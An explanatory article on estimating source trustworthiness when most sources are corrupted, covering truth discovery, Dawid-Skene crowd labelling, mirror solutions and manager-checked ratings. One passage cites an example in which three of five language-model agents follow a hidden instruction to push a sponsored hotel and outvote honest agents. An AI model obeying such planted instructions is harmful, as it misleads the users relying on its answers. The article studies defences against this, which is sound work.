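# Estimating the trustworthiness of sources when most of them are corrupted

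## How agreement is used to judge sources, and why it needs an honest majority

Estimating the trustworthiness of sources means deciding how much each of several conflicting reports should count when nobody can check most of them directly. Database researchers, who met the problem when merging records from many websites, call it truth discovery or data fusion. It also arises when a company pays online workers to label images, a marketplace ranks sellers by customer ratings, or a program puts one question to several language models and has to return one answer. Most proposed methods assume that a source that often agrees with the others is probably reliable. This works while honest sources are the largest group in agreement, but it can fail badly when they are not.

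If a person looks up when a pharmacy closes and finds five websites that list its hours, each website is a source, meaning anything that supplies claims, labels, ratings, model updates or answers. An honest source is one whose reports track the truth. It may occasionally list a wrong hour, but its errors aren't meant to mislead. A corrupted source may report anything, including whatever an adversary chooses. If the pharmacy closes at 6 p.m. and three of the sites list 8 p.m., those three are coordinated, meaning they agree on a false answer. The effect on a vote is the same whether their owners conspired or all three took the hour from one bad directory. The honest fraction, written α, is the share of sources that are honest (two fifths here), and a corrupted majority means that α is below one half.

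A site's trust weight is a number that determines how much its listing counts in the combined answer. An agreement-based method sets these weights only by comparing the sources' reports with one another. The alternative is to use an anchor, which is an item whose true answer the person knows without relying on the sites, such as the hours of a second pharmacy whose door sign they have read. A source the person independently knows to be honest can also be an anchor.

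### The reweighting loop

The simplest agreement-based method is a vote in which every source has the same weight. In *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2015) object that such a vote assumes all sources are equally reliable, and they describe the procedure that most of its replacements share. The procedure starts by giving each source a weight, usually the same for all. It computes a provisional answer for each item by weighted vote, scores each source by how well its reports match those answers, and turns the scores into new weights for the next vote, repeating until the answers or the weights stop changing. Some versions minimise the total weighted distance between reports and answers, and others fit a probability model, but both kinds alternate between estimating the answers and estimating the weights.

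The loop can overrule a majority on a single item. In the survey's illustration, three sources list birthplaces for six politicians, and two of them list Kenya for Barack Obama. The third, which lists Hawaii, is right about all six politicians, while the other two are right about one and three. If votes are weighted in proportion to those records, Hawaii gets six and Kenya gets four.

In *Integrating Conflicting Data*, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava use Bayes' rule to derive how much weight a source should get based on its accuracy. If the sources are independent and the n possible false answers are equally likely, a source with accuracy A should get a weight of ln(nA/(1−A)). On a yes/no question n is 1, so a source that is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, one that is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, and one that is right half the time gets 0. A source that is right 40% of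 the time gets −0.41, which means its report is evidence for the opposite answer.

The difficulty is that the loop estimates A from provisional answers, and the first of these come from a vote with equal weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge in their survey that results may therefore depend on most sources being good, which is often not the case on hard tasks. They cite one task of extracting facts from text in which 62% of the true responses came from only one or two of 18 systems.

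### When agreement is evidence

The case for trusting a majority goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its two conditions for a choice between two answers. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters must be right or wrong independently of one another. The probability that the majority of an odd-numbered group is right then rises with the size of the group and approaches 1.

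Suppose five independent sources answer a yes/no question, and each is right 60% of the time. The probability that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4², or 0.346. For exactly four it is 0.259, and for all five 0.078. A majority vote is therefore right 68.3% of the time, which is better than any one source. If each source is right only 40% of the time, the same calculation gives 31.7%, which is worse than any one source. Adding sources widens the gap. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, put the majority's chance of being right at 97.9%, so at 40% it would be 2.1%.

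The votes alone do not show which of these situations holds. Goodin and Estlund (2004), in *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities*, point out that if a large electorate of independent and equally competent voters splits 60 to 40, then each voter's probability of being right was either about 0.60 or about 0.40. We have to choose between the two values on other grounds, such as how likely people are to be misled on that subject.

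Independence is the more fragile condition. Sources that never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they share evidence or a way of interpreting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry includes a later theorem that allows for this. Under it, as a group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that its shared circumstances, such as common evidence, point towards the truth, leaving aside circumstances that point neither way. A thousand websites that copy one directory are about as reliable as the directory. Goodin and Estlund interpret the United States Senate's vote on the Gulf of Tonkin resolution in this way. They give the count as 98 to 2, though it was 88 to 2, which is almost the same proportion. They find it incredible that senators could be either 98% or 2% reliable, so they conclude that the senators relied on one biased source.

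Copying does similar damage on ordinary websites. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared 55 sites with stock data and 38 sites with flight data, all collected in 2011. The most common value was correct for 90.8% of the stock items and 86.4% of the flight items, but on flight items where between 50% and 60% of the sites agreed, it was correct only half the time. Several groups of flight sites shared their data, including a group of four whose accuracy was 53%. When the researchers kept only one site from each group, the most common value was correct for 92.7% of flight items. The flight figures are more reliable than the stock figures because the researchers checked them against the airlines' own websites, which they treated as correct. Their reference answers for stocks came from a vote among five well-known financial sites, so the stock figures partly measure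 agreement between two votes rather than accuracy.

### Scattered and coordinated errors

A corrupted majority can lose the vote if its members give different wrong answers. Suppose four of ten sites are honest and list the correct hour. If the six corrupted sites each list a different wrong hour, the correct hour wins with four votes, since each wrong hour gets only one. If all six list the same wrong hour, that hour wins by six votes to four.

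If a fraction α of the sources is honest and always right, and the corrupted sources spread evenly over n false answers, the true answer is the most common when α > (1−α)/n, or equivalently α > 1/(n+1). With nine false answers, an honest fraction just above 10% is enough. For independent sources that err at random, Dong and colleagues prove the corresponding result that the most common answer is the most probable one as long as the error rate stays below n/(n+1).

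List and Goodin calculated how large a group this takes. In one of their examples, each voter chooses among five options, picking the correct one with probability 0.3, three wrong ones with probability 0.2 each, and the remaining wrong one with probability 0.1. The correct option wins the most votes 65.3% of the time with 51 voters and 98.0% of the time with 301, even though each voter is wrong 70% of the time.

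Corrupted sources can remove this protection by coordinating. If they all choose the same false answer, the effect is the same as if n were 1, and the threshold goes back to one half, however many false answers exist. A yes/no question has only one false answer, so sources that always answer wrongly will agree with each other even if nobody arranged it. Sources that guess do less harm there, since about half of their guesses are right. An honest majority is also not always enough. If six of ten sources are honest but only three of those six are right, four coordinated sources can still outvote those three.

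Reweighting makes a coordinated error worse. Dong and colleagues give an example in which five sources list the employers of five database researchers. Source 1 is right about all five, while Sources 4 and 5 copy from Source 3, with some copying errors. An equal-weight vote gets three of the five employers wrong. The table compares each source's actual accuracy with the score it would get against that vote.

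| | Correct entries | Entries matching the first vote |
|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Source 2 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Source 3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Source 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Source 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |

The wrong answer for researcher David DeWitt's employer won the first round by three votes to two. If the matching scores become the new weights, it wins the second round by 2.8 to 0.6. Further rounds change nothing, because the provisional answers now produce the same weights again.

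### The swap argument

Computing the weights more cleverly would not solve the problem in general. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a paper on combining the answers of several language models, gives a short proof of this for rules that receive only the sources' final answers. The rules are anonymous, meaning that they treat all sources alike, and answer-symmetric, meaning that renaming the answers renames the output in the same way and changes nothing else. In the proof, every honest source reports the true answer, and every corrupted source reports the same false answer.

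Ideally, such a rule would have two guarantees. The minority guarantee is that the rule selects the true answer more than half the time whenever fewer than half of the sources are corrupted. The majority guarantee is that it selects the true answer at least half the time when corrupted sources have the narrowest possible majority, such as three out of five. According to Proposition 1, no rule of this kind has both.

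For the proof with five sources, suppose the true answer is A, three honest sources report A and two corrupted sources report B. A rule with the minority guarantee selects A with a probability above one half. If the labels A and B are exchanged, three sources report B and two report A, so by answer-symmetry the rule selects B with a probability above one half. By anonymity, it makes no difference which three sources report B. The rule receives the same reports when A is true, two honest sources report A and three coordinated corrupted sources report B. It therefore selects B with a probability above one half in that case too, and selects the true answer less than half the time.

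A rule can meet either guarantee alone. Majority voting meets the minority guarantee. Always picking the less common of two answers meets the majority guarantee, but is wrong whenever honest sources are in the majority. Tossing a coin between the two reported answers also meets the majority guarantee, since it selects the true one exactly half the time.

Proposition 1 concerns a single question, but the same exchange works for a whole table of reports on many questions, which is what the reweighting loop uses. Suppose three sources give one answer on every item and two sources give another. The table is the same whether the three are honest or the two are. A method that computes weights from the table therefore produces the same weights in both cases, and those weights cannot be right in both.

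### What could break the symmetry

A better method could change any of the proof's conditions. Treating all sources alike is reasonable only for someone who knows nothing about them. Someone who knows that one of the two sites listing 6 p.m. is honest can rule out the answer given by the other three. An anchor item, such as the pharmacy with the known door sign, helps less directly, because sites that get its hours wrong lose weight on every other item. This relies on what the truth-discovery survey calls source consistency, the assumption that a source is about equally likely to be right on every item. A corrupted source that answers correctly on the anchors and falsely elsewhere violates this assumption. Still, the survey reports that even a small set of known answers can improve results.

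Some answers can also be more plausible than others before we count how many sources give each one. For example, if pharmacies in the town aren't allowed to stay open after 7 p.m., a listed closing time of 8 p.m. is already doubtful.

The remaining condition is that the rule uses only final answers. In an example from *The Consensus Trap*, a travel assistant consults five language-model agents, three of which follow a hidden instruction to recommend a sponsored hotel. The other two find that the hotel has too few rooms for the group, but they lose the vote, even though their objection is easy to check and would rule the hotel out. *The Consensus Trap* proposes that agents take turns extending one shared piece of reasoning, so that such an objection can influence the answer before it is final.

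Statistical assumptions about how honest sources err can also break the symmetry, even without an anchor. Dong and colleagues recover four of the five employers in their example by looking for copying. They recover the fifth when they also give more weight to the sources that then appear more accurate. Suppose independent sources err 20% of the time and each item has ten equally likely false values. Two independent sources then share a false value on 0.4% of items, whereas a source that copies 80% of its entries from another shares one on about 16%. Heavy overlap in unusual values is therefore a sign of copying, and the method discounts the copies. The method works here because the copiers agree with one another more than independent sources would. It would have little to detect if corrupted sources agreed no more often than honest ones normally do.

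## Crowd labelling: when the model of workers turns upside down

Detecting copied errors requires a statistical model of how honest sources make mistakes. Researchers have developed such models in detail for crowd labelling, in which a company posts images, documents or search results on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and pays workers to sort them into categories. Gao and Zhou note in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels* (2016) that a company can collect hundreds of thousands of labels in a few hours at about a cent each, but that many workers are unskilled and some are spammers. The company therefore asks several workers to label each item and needs a rule for combining their answers.

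The statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published the best-known rule in 1979, as a method for estimating patients' true responses from recorded answers. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), a review of the field, treats the move from majority voting to probabilistic models of this kind as a milestone. The method is still a standard baseline. For example, *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints* (2026) uses it as one of three.

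### The Dawid–Skene model

In the two-class version that Gao and Zhou analyse, every item has an unobserved true label, 0 or 1. Each worker has a fixed accuracy p, the probability of labelling any given item correctly, and workers err independently of one another. Researchers call this the one-coin model because a single biased coin describes each worker. Dawid and Skene's full model gives each worker a confusion matrix, a table with the probability of each answer for each true label, so a worker can be better at recognising one class than another.

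Dawid and Skene used expectation-maximisation (EM), a version of the reweighting loop, to estimate the labels and the workers' accuracies jointly. EM starts from provisional labels, often from a majority vote, and then repeats two calculations.

The first calculation updates the accuracies. Let q be the current probability that an item's true label is 1. A worker who answered 1 on that item gets a credit of q, and a worker who answered 0 gets 1−q. Each worker's new accuracy is their average credit over all the items they labelled.

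The second calculation updates the labels. When the two classes are equally common, the new q for an item satisfies

ln(q/(1−q)) = (sum of ln(p/(1−p)) over workers who answered 1) − (sum of ln(p/(1−p)) over workers who answered 0).

Suppose a worker with an estimated accuracy of 90% answers 1 and two workers with estimated accuracies of 60% answer 0. The right-hand side is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41, or about 1.39, which gives q = 0.8, so the more accurate worker outweighs the other two combined. In the next accuracy update, that worker gets a credit of 0.8 for this item and the others get 0.2 each.

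The worker's log-odds weight, ln(p/(1−p)), is the one Dong and colleagues derive for a yes/no question. A round of EM never lowers the likelihood, which is the probability the model gives to the observed labels, but EM can still stop at a poor solution. In particular, an estimated accuracy of exactly 0 or 1 never changes again, so Gao and Zhou keep every estimate slightly away from both values.

### Two solutions with the same likelihood

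For a single item from equally common classes, the model gives the workers' answers the probability

½ × P(answers if the truth is 1) + ½ × P(answers if the truth is 0).

The first of these terms multiplies p for every worker who answered 1 and 1−p for every worker who answered 0. The second term does the reverse. If we replace every accuracy p with 1−p, the two terms swap and their sum stays the same. This holds for every item, so the likelihood of the whole table of answers is also unchanged. In the label update, the same replacement turns every q into 1−q.

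Every solution therefore has a mirror image that fits the data equally well, with all the labels reversed and all the accuracies subtracted from one. This is the swap argument in statistical form. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because they also fit both solutions equally well. With more than two classes, there are more such solutions. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, recover workers' confusion matrices only up to a renaming of the classes, and three classes allow six renamings. Their analysis also relies on some workers being reasonably well trained.

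Knowing how common each class is can reveal whether a worker is usually right or usually wrong. Suppose 70% of the items are 1s. A worker who is right 90% of the time answers 1 on 66% of items (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1), while a worker who is wrong 90% of the time answers 1 on only 34%. Someone who knows the 70% figure from another source can tell them apart. Gao and Zhou use the same relation to find starting values for EM, but they have to estimate the class frequency from the workers' answers. Their equation for it has two solutions that add up to one, such as 70% and 30%, and choosing the wrong one reverses every label. If the classes are equally common, even knowing the frequency doesn't help, because every worker answers 1 half the time.

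Gao and Zhou choose between the mirror solutions by convention, keeping the one in which the workers' average accuracy is above one half. Their guarantee for the labels therefore assumes that the true average is above one half by at least a small margin, which is less than 0.002 for 100 workers and 200,000 items.

### Five workers, three of whom lie

Suppose five workers label many items from two equally common classes. Two are honest and right 90% of the time, while the other three are corrupted and wrong 90% of the time. All five err independently, so the data satisfy the model exactly.

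Two honest workers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens on 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%, of items. Two corrupted workers also agree on 82%, but an honest and a corrupted worker agree on only 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 18%. Each corrupted worker is compared with two corrupted and two honest workers, so their mean agreement is 50%. Each honest worker is compared with one honest and three corrupted workers, which gives 34%. A method that trusts workers according to how often they agree with the others would therefore rank all three corrupted workers above both honest ones.

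Reweighting then makes the labels worse. An equal-weight vote mislabels 77.5% of the items. A corrupted worker agrees with 84% of those labels, and an honest worker with 32%. If these agreement rates become the new weights, any two corrupted workers have a combined weight of 1.69, while the remaining corrupted worker and both honest workers together have only 1.48. The honest workers can no longer affect any label, and the share of wrong labels rises to 97.2%. Log-odds weights produce the same labels in this round, and the table shows their results for one more round.

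| Labels from | Corrupted worker's score | Honest worker's score | Items labelled wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight vote | none yet | none yet | 77.5% |
| First reweighting | 84% | 32% | 97.2% |
| Second reweighting | 91% | 12% | 99.1% |

Further rounds change almost nothing. The estimated accuracies settle near 90% for the corrupted workers and 10% for the honest ones, which is the mirror image of the truth. Gao and Zhou's convention of choosing by average accuracy keeps this mirror solution, because its average is 58% and the true average is 42%.

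### What one known answer settles

We can tell from the workers' answers which workers belong together, and that each one is either right about 90% of the time or wrong about 90% of the time. We just can't tell which of the two solutions is real.

Suppose the company's own staff establish the true label of one item. An answer on that item fits a solution if it is true and the solution marks the worker as honest, or if it is false and the solution marks the worker as corrupted. Each of the five answers has a 90% probability of fitting the right solution, and any answer that doesn't fit it fits its mirror image, so we can choose whichever solution fits at least three of the five. This choice is correct with probability 0.9⁵ + 5 × 0.9⁴ × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9³ × 0.1², or 99.1%. With three known items and fifteen answers, the chance of choosing wrongly falls to about one in 30,000. One known item is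 enough for 99.1% only because the unlabelled items have already sorted the workers into groups. Scoring each worker separately against known answers would take many more known items.

Once we have the right solution, the liars become useful. A worker with 10% accuracy has a log-odds weight of −2.20, so their vote for 1 counts the same as an honest worker's vote for 0. The two honest workers alone would get 90% of the labels right if a coin toss settled their disagreements, while all five workers together get 99.1% right. Gao and Zhou measure a worker's usefulness by effective ability, the larger of p and 1−p. By this measure, a consistent liar is as useful as an equally consistent honest worker, and someone who guesses has an effective ability of one half and adds nothing.

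Negative weights can improve accuracy even when liars are in the minority. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates twelve annotators, two of them adversarial, with five labels per item. Majority voting recovered 87.3% of the true labels, a vote weighted by estimated reliability recovered 88.1%, and Dawid–Skene recovered 94.4%. When mediocre annotators replaced the two adversarial ones, Dawid–Skene's lead over the other rules shrank to 3.0–3.5 percentage points.

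The one-item repair fails if the corrupted workers recognise the test item. If all three answer it truthfully, at least three of the five answers fit the mirror solution, and we wrongly choose that solution every time. The company therefore has to make its test items indistinguishable from the rest.

Current projects often use more known answers than the minimum. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) ran Dawid–Skene on the outputs of two language-model classifiers, using 400 human labels to set its starting values and a prior that favours accurate classifiers. With only two sources, the human labels are needed both to rule out a mirror image and to help show which classifier is more accurate, since the rate at which the two agree can't show the latter.

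In some systems the sources are programs. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) describes software whose users write short labelling rules, such as one that checks whether "causes" appears between the names of a chemical and a disease. The software estimates each rule's accuracy from its agreements and disagreements with the others, without using true labels. The paper reports that using these estimates improved predictive performance by 5.81% over weighting the rules equally. An honest majority is easier to assume here, since the user writes the rules and wants them to work. Users also have a small labelled set for development, and checking against it would probably expose a reversed solution.

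### Failure before one half

In the five-worker example, the honest and corrupted workers are equally consistent, so the head count decides which solution wins. That is a special case. If honest workers have an average accuracy h and corrupted workers an average accuracy c, the average-accuracy convention selects the right solution only when

αh + (1−α)c > ½.

If honest workers are right 90% of the time (h) and corrupted workers 10% of the time (c), the honest fraction α must be above one half to keep the labels from reversing. If honest workers are right only 60% of the time, α must be above 80%, so a corrupted minority of just over 20% is enough to reverse the labels. Honest workers who find the task hard are close to guessing, so a few workers who consistently lie can outweigh them.

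The threshold can also fall. If corrupted workers guess at random, c is 50%, and any honest fraction satisfies the inequality as long as h is above 50%. Gao and Zhou analyse a crowd in which a few experts are always right and everyone else guesses at random. With 10,000 workers, 100 of them experts, majority voting would still be wrong on about 16% of items. Gao and Zhou prove that Dawid–Skene's error falls exponentially with the number of experts, even when the experts' share of the crowd tends to zero.

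Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, simulated a case between these extremes. Their pool had 40 normal workers with a mean accuracy of 60%, 5 experts with a mean of 85%, and 0 to 40 adversaries with a mean of 15%. Given those means, the pool's average accuracy drops below 50% when the 17th adversary joins, at which point adversaries make up 27% of the pool.

A vote weighted by each worker's past agreement with the consensus did worse than a plain majority vote once adversaries made up around 30% of the pool. The same weighting had raised accuracy from 71% to 78% in another experiment. Its weights are agreement rates between 0 and 1, so they can reduce a liar's influence but can't reverse the vote. A version of EM that updates after every question and a Bayesian method that learns less from uncertain labels both maintained their accuracy with up to about 35% adversaries, though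 their results became more erratic as adversaries joined.

These two methods probably did better than the workers' answers alone would allow. Burke and Klein's system was given the identities of the five experts and consulted them when a label remained uncertain. The experts therefore served as anchors, which may be why the methods held up after the pool's average accuracy fell below one half. The experiment also used only simulated workers whose errors were independent.

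### Discarding extreme estimates

Liars can look highly accurate if they copy each other instead of answering independently. Workers who copy each other's answers always agree, and under the Dawid–Skene model, independent workers can do that only if all of them are always right or all of them are always wrong. A fit that ignores the copying therefore pushes the copiers' estimated accuracies towards 1 or 0, and either extreme gives them very large weights.

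*Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion* (Ma and Olshevsky, 2020) presents M-MSR (Matrix-Mean-Subsequence-Reduced), a method for crowds with such workers. On yes/no questions, it assigns each worker a skill s = 2p − 1, which ranges from −1 (always wrong) to 1 (always right). For two independent workers, twice their agreement rate minus one equals the product of their skills. In the five-worker example, the honest workers have a skill of 0.8 and the corrupted ones −0.8, so the product is 0.64 (2 × 0.82 − 1) for two workers of the same kind and −0.64 (2 × 0.18 − 1) for a mixed pair.

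Each colleague thus provides an estimate of a worker's skill, which is the value for the pair divided by the colleague's own estimated skill. A colleague who copies from others can make this estimate very wrong, so M-MSR discards the F highest and F lowest estimates for each worker, averages the rest and repeats the procedure for everyone. F is an upper limit on the number of corrupted colleagues who share tasks with any one worker. The calculation uses absolute values, and a final step assigns plus and minus signs to match the observed agreements as closely as possible.

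The method still needs an honest majority in two places. Discarding F estimates from each end works only if every worker has at least 2F + 1 colleagues, so corrupted colleagues must be a minority around each worker. The final step also needs an honest majority because it can't remove the mirror solution, since reversing every sign leaves all the products unchanged. Ma and Olshevsky assume that most workers follow the Dawid–Skene model.

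Their theoretical guarantee is weaker still. If the platform assigns tasks to random pairs from n workers, the guarantee covers a corrupted share of up to roughly 1/(2 ln ln n). This share shrinks as the crowd grows, but so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion workers. They say an earlier algorithm by Kleindessner and Awasthi tolerates the corruption of nearly half the workers if most workers label most of the items.

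In the main simulation, 80 workers label 1,600 yes/no items. Sixty are normal workers, with accuracies from 45% to 85%, who each label about 4% of the items. The other twenty are right only 30% of the time, each label about 40% of the items, and work in five groups whose members submit identical answers. The competing methods were wrong on more than 60% of the items, while M-MSR's error stayed below 20% most of the time.

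The corrupted workers are a quarter of this crowd but supply about three quarters of the labels. When Ma and Olshevsky had each of them label only about 5% of the items, almost every method kept its error below one half. At 10%, the corrupted workers supplied about 45% of the labels and again dominated the competing methods, and the average accuracy of all labels fell from about 55% to 49%. For an open platform, the share of labels that come from corrupted workers can therefore be a better warning than their share of accounts.

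The researchers also varied the attack in other ways:

- When they raised the number of corrupted workers from 0 to 40, M-MSR was the only method that coped with as many as 28 of the 80, or 35%.
- When all twenty corrupted workers answered independently, a competing method that combines EM with an algorithm by Ibrahim and colleagues brought its error below 20%. Identical answers had been much of the problem.
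- When the corrupted workers' accuracy rose from 0 to 50%, M-MSR's error rose from 0 to about 35%. It fell back to 0 as their accuracy approached 100%.

The last result suggests that an informed attacker would respond to negative weights by having workers answer correctly about half the time. Anyone who can identify workers who always lie can recover the right answers by reversing theirs, but reversing answers that are right about half the time reveals little.

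Ma and Olshevsky then added corrupted workers to 17 real datasets. These workers all gave the same answers, were wrong 90% of the time and each labelled half of the items. On five of the larger datasets, the competing methods' error quickly rose to 90%. One of these datasets, which labels images as related to fashion or not, has 196 workers but only about three labels per image. Six corrupted workers, each labelling half the images, would therefore supply about as many labels as all the original workers combined. M-MSR's error stayed near 10% on the five datasets until about half the workers were corrupted, then also rose to 90%.

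Both figures come from the corrupted workers, whose answers are wrong 90% of the time. Accepting those answers gives a 90% error rate, and reversing them gives 10%. The jump at one half is a switch between the mirror solutions. M-MSR's success on these five datasets thus depended on the liars being almost perfectly consistent. Overall, it had the lowest error on 16 of the 17 datasets, all except a set of emotion ratings on which even the original workers were wrong 51% of the time. Other methods did better on some datasets to which the researchers added no corrupted workers.

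### When a plain vote does better

Dawid–Skene can also do worse than majority voting when nobody is lying. Gao and Zhou (first circulated in 2013) include an example by Nihar Shah with two types of item, one common and one rare. Half the workers are right 80% of the time on the common type and guess on the rare type, and the other half do the reverse. This violates the assumption that a worker is equally accurate on every item.

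Suppose there are 1,000 workers and a million items, of which 1,000 are rare. Over all the items, the specialists in the common type have an accuracy of almost exactly 80%, so they get a log-odds weight of about 1.39. The specialists in the rare type appear to be guessing and get a weight close to zero. Dawid–Skene therefore labels the common items very well, but on the rare ones it relies almost entirely on workers who are guessing. A majority vote gives both groups the same weight, so on a rare item the guesses roughly cancel out and the 500 specialists in the rare type determine the result.

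Gao and Zhou prove that, in large enough datasets of this kind, there is at least a 30% chance that Dawid–Skene's error is equivalent to mislabelling one eighth or more of the rare items, which would be 125 labels in the example above. The majority vote's error shrinks exponentially with the number of workers, and at this size it would almost certainly make no mistakes. 125 wrong labels in a million is a tiny loss, but it could matter a lot if the rare items are the important ones, such as the few dangerous posts in a large moderation queue.

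The example also shows how corrupted workers could get around a method that estimates one accuracy per worker. They could label the common items honestly, earn a high weight, and lie only on the few items they care about. Gao and Zhou suggest estimating each worker's area of expertise as well, but leave open whether such a method would have any guarantee.

### Questions without a track record

All of these methods need many similar items on which to compare the workers. Guo and Kong (2024) consider a single yes/no question in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, presented at the ACM Web Conference in 2025. The honest experts are equally accurate but may make correlated errors. The adversaries know the truth, see everyone's reports and can coordinate. Nobody can identify the liars and reverse their votes, because there are no earlier answers from which to estimate each expert's accuracy.

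Guo and Kong measure a rule by its regret, the extra error it makes in the worst case compared with someone who sees only the honest reports and knows how they relate to the truth. They prove that the best rule is a truncated mean if error is measured as the absolute distance between the forecast and the truth, and the corrupted share is small enough. When up to k experts may be corrupted, this rule discards the k highest and the k lowest reports and averages the rest. Suppose up to two of ten forecasters may be corrupted, and seven predict rain while three predict dry weather. Discarding two forecasts of each kind leaves five for rain and one for dry weather, so the rule gives an 83% chance of rain.

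The part of the regret that adversaries cause grows at most in proportion to γ/(1−2γ), where γ = 1−α is the corrupted share of experts. This ratio is 0.125 when 10% of the experts are corrupted, 0.5 at 25% and 4.5 at 45%, and it grows without bound as γ approaches one half. The regret doesn't depend on the number of experts, so recruiting more doesn't help if the same share is corrupted.

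## Crowd ratings checked by a manager on a few items

One known answer can correct a crowd of two honest workers and three liars because the workers' other answers already split them into two groups. Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that a similar approach works for large crowds where each person rates only some of the items. In their basic setting, n raters judge n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At least αn of the raters are honest, and the rest may submit any ratings. The manager, who runs the task, also rates a small random sample of the items. The aim is to select the best βn items.

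One of the paper's examples is peer grading in online courses. Suppose 10,000 students each submit an essay and grade some of the others, and the instructor wants to find the best 1,000, so β is 10%. Students may collude to raise one another's grades, and the instructor has time to read only a few hundred essays. Test questions with an answer key wouldn't help much here, because essays, translations and drawings can be good in many different ways. The method only requires that the instructor can rate such work.

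### Why the manager rates last

The corrupted raters may know how the honest ones behave, see all earlier ratings and coordinate with one another. The manager therefore rates the sample only after everyone else has finished.

Suppose the instructor graded 200 essays first and the grades leaked. Colluding students could copy the instructor's grades on those 200 and inflate their friends' grades among the other 9,800, and comparing their grades with the instructor's would not reveal it. If the instructor instead picks 200 essays at random after the students have graded, and a group has inflated the grades of a tenth of all essays, the sample should include about 20 of those essays.

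*Supervised Distributed Computing* (2026) studies a supervisor who gives computing tasks to workers, most of whom are corrupted. It similarly assumes that the adversary knows everything that has happened so far but can't predict the supervisor's future random choices.

### The permuted-copy attack

Without the manager's ratings, a corrupted majority could make itself indistinguishable from the honest raters. Suppose a fifth of the students are honest, and a group of colluders of the same size agrees on a random renumbering of the essays. If essay 1 becomes essay 6,204, the colluders give essay 6,204 the grades that honest students would give essay 1, with the same leniency and the same rate of random errors. They do the same for every other essay.

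Four such groups, each with its own renumbering, can make up the rest of the class. As in the swap argument, the members of each group agree with one another exactly as much as the honest students do, so the grades are consistent with any of the five groups being the honest one.

If we already know each group's list of the best 1,000 essays, a few ratings by the instructor are enough to identify the honest list. Suppose each essay is either good or bad, with 1,000 good ones, and the instructor reads 100 at random. About ten of them will be good. The honest list contains all ten, while a permuted list contains about one. The chance that any of the four false lists contains as many of these good essays as the honest one is less than one in 3,000.

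The manager has only a few lists to compare, however many raters and items there are. At most 1/α separate groups can be as large as the honest one, so if α is 20%, there are at most five. It is harder to recover the lists from ratings that cover only a small part of the table.

### Filling in the missing ratings

If two students each grade 20 of the 10,000 essays at random, the chance that they have any essay in common is about 4%, so methods that compare raters pair by pair, such as Ma and Olshevsky's, would usually have nothing to compare. Steinhardt and colleagues instead use the whole table of ratings at once.

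Their first algorithm fills in a table, M, with one row per rater and one column for each of the m items. An entry of 1 means the item is among that rater's best βm items, 0 means it isn't, and values in between are allowed. The algorithm chooses the entries that maximise the sum of each submitted rating multiplied by its entry in M, counting missing ratings as zero. If it did only this, it would select the items each rater had scored highly and give no information about the other items.

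The rows have to share information, and a limit on the table's nuclear norm ensures that they do. Any table can be written as a sum of layers, where every row of a layer is a multiple of the same pattern. In a standard version of this decomposition, the sizes of the layers are the table's singular values, and the nuclear norm is their sum. If 100 raters all pick the same 100 items, one layer describes the whole table, and its nuclear norm is √(100 × 100), or 100. If each rater picks 100 items that nobody else picks, the table needs 100 layers of size 10, and its nuclear norm is 1,000. Both tables contain 10,000 ones, but the second uses ten times as much of the limit.

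The limit therefore favours tables in which many rows are alike. Honest raters roughly agree on the ranking, so their rows should be nearly identical, and the algorithm can combine a few ratings from each into one complete list. Limiting the number of layers directly would serve the same purpose, but using the nuclear norm makes the problem convex, so standard optimisation methods can solve it.

Steinhardt and colleagues set the limit at

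(2/(αε)) × √(αβnm),

where ε is the loss of quality that the manager will accept. The square root is the nuclear norm of the honest rows alone. The factor 1/α leaves room for all the permuted copies, since the algorithm can't yet tell which group to leave out. The remaining factor, 2/ε, comes from the proof, and they don't know whether it is necessary.

The limit also gives corrupted raters a way to affect the honest rows, because all the rows share it. The main technical step in the proof is to show that this influence is small. Random noise can lower the average quality of the honest rows by up to ε, and the corrupted raters' use of the shared limit can lower it by about another 1.4ε. The proof starts from a smaller ε so that the total stays within the target.

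### Why each row has a maximum total

The algorithm also caps each row's total at βm, so spammers can't gain influence by praising too many items. Suppose there were no cap, and the algorithm counted ratings above one half in an item's favour and lower ratings against it. Honest raters would give high ratings to 10% of the items. A group of spammers could all give the highest rating to the same random half of the items and the lowest to the rest.

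In an example that follows the calculation by Steinhardt and colleagues, 200 of 1,000 raters are honest. Without the cap, a group of 60 spammers would add 22% more to the algorithm's total per unit of nuclear norm than all 200 honest raters. The 800 corrupted raters could form 13 such groups, and the algorithm would include their picks before the honest ones. The manager would have to raise the limit by a further factor of about 1/β to fit the honest rows in as well. With the cap, a spammer's row can pick no more items than an honest one.

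### Choosing rows with the manager's ratings

The second algorithm scores each row by adding up the manager's ratings of the items that the row picks. It averages the αn rows with the highest scores, which gives every item a number between 0 and 1. It then randomly selects at most βm items, using each item's number as its chance of selection. If the selected items do clearly worse on the manager's ratings than the average did, the algorithm draws again.

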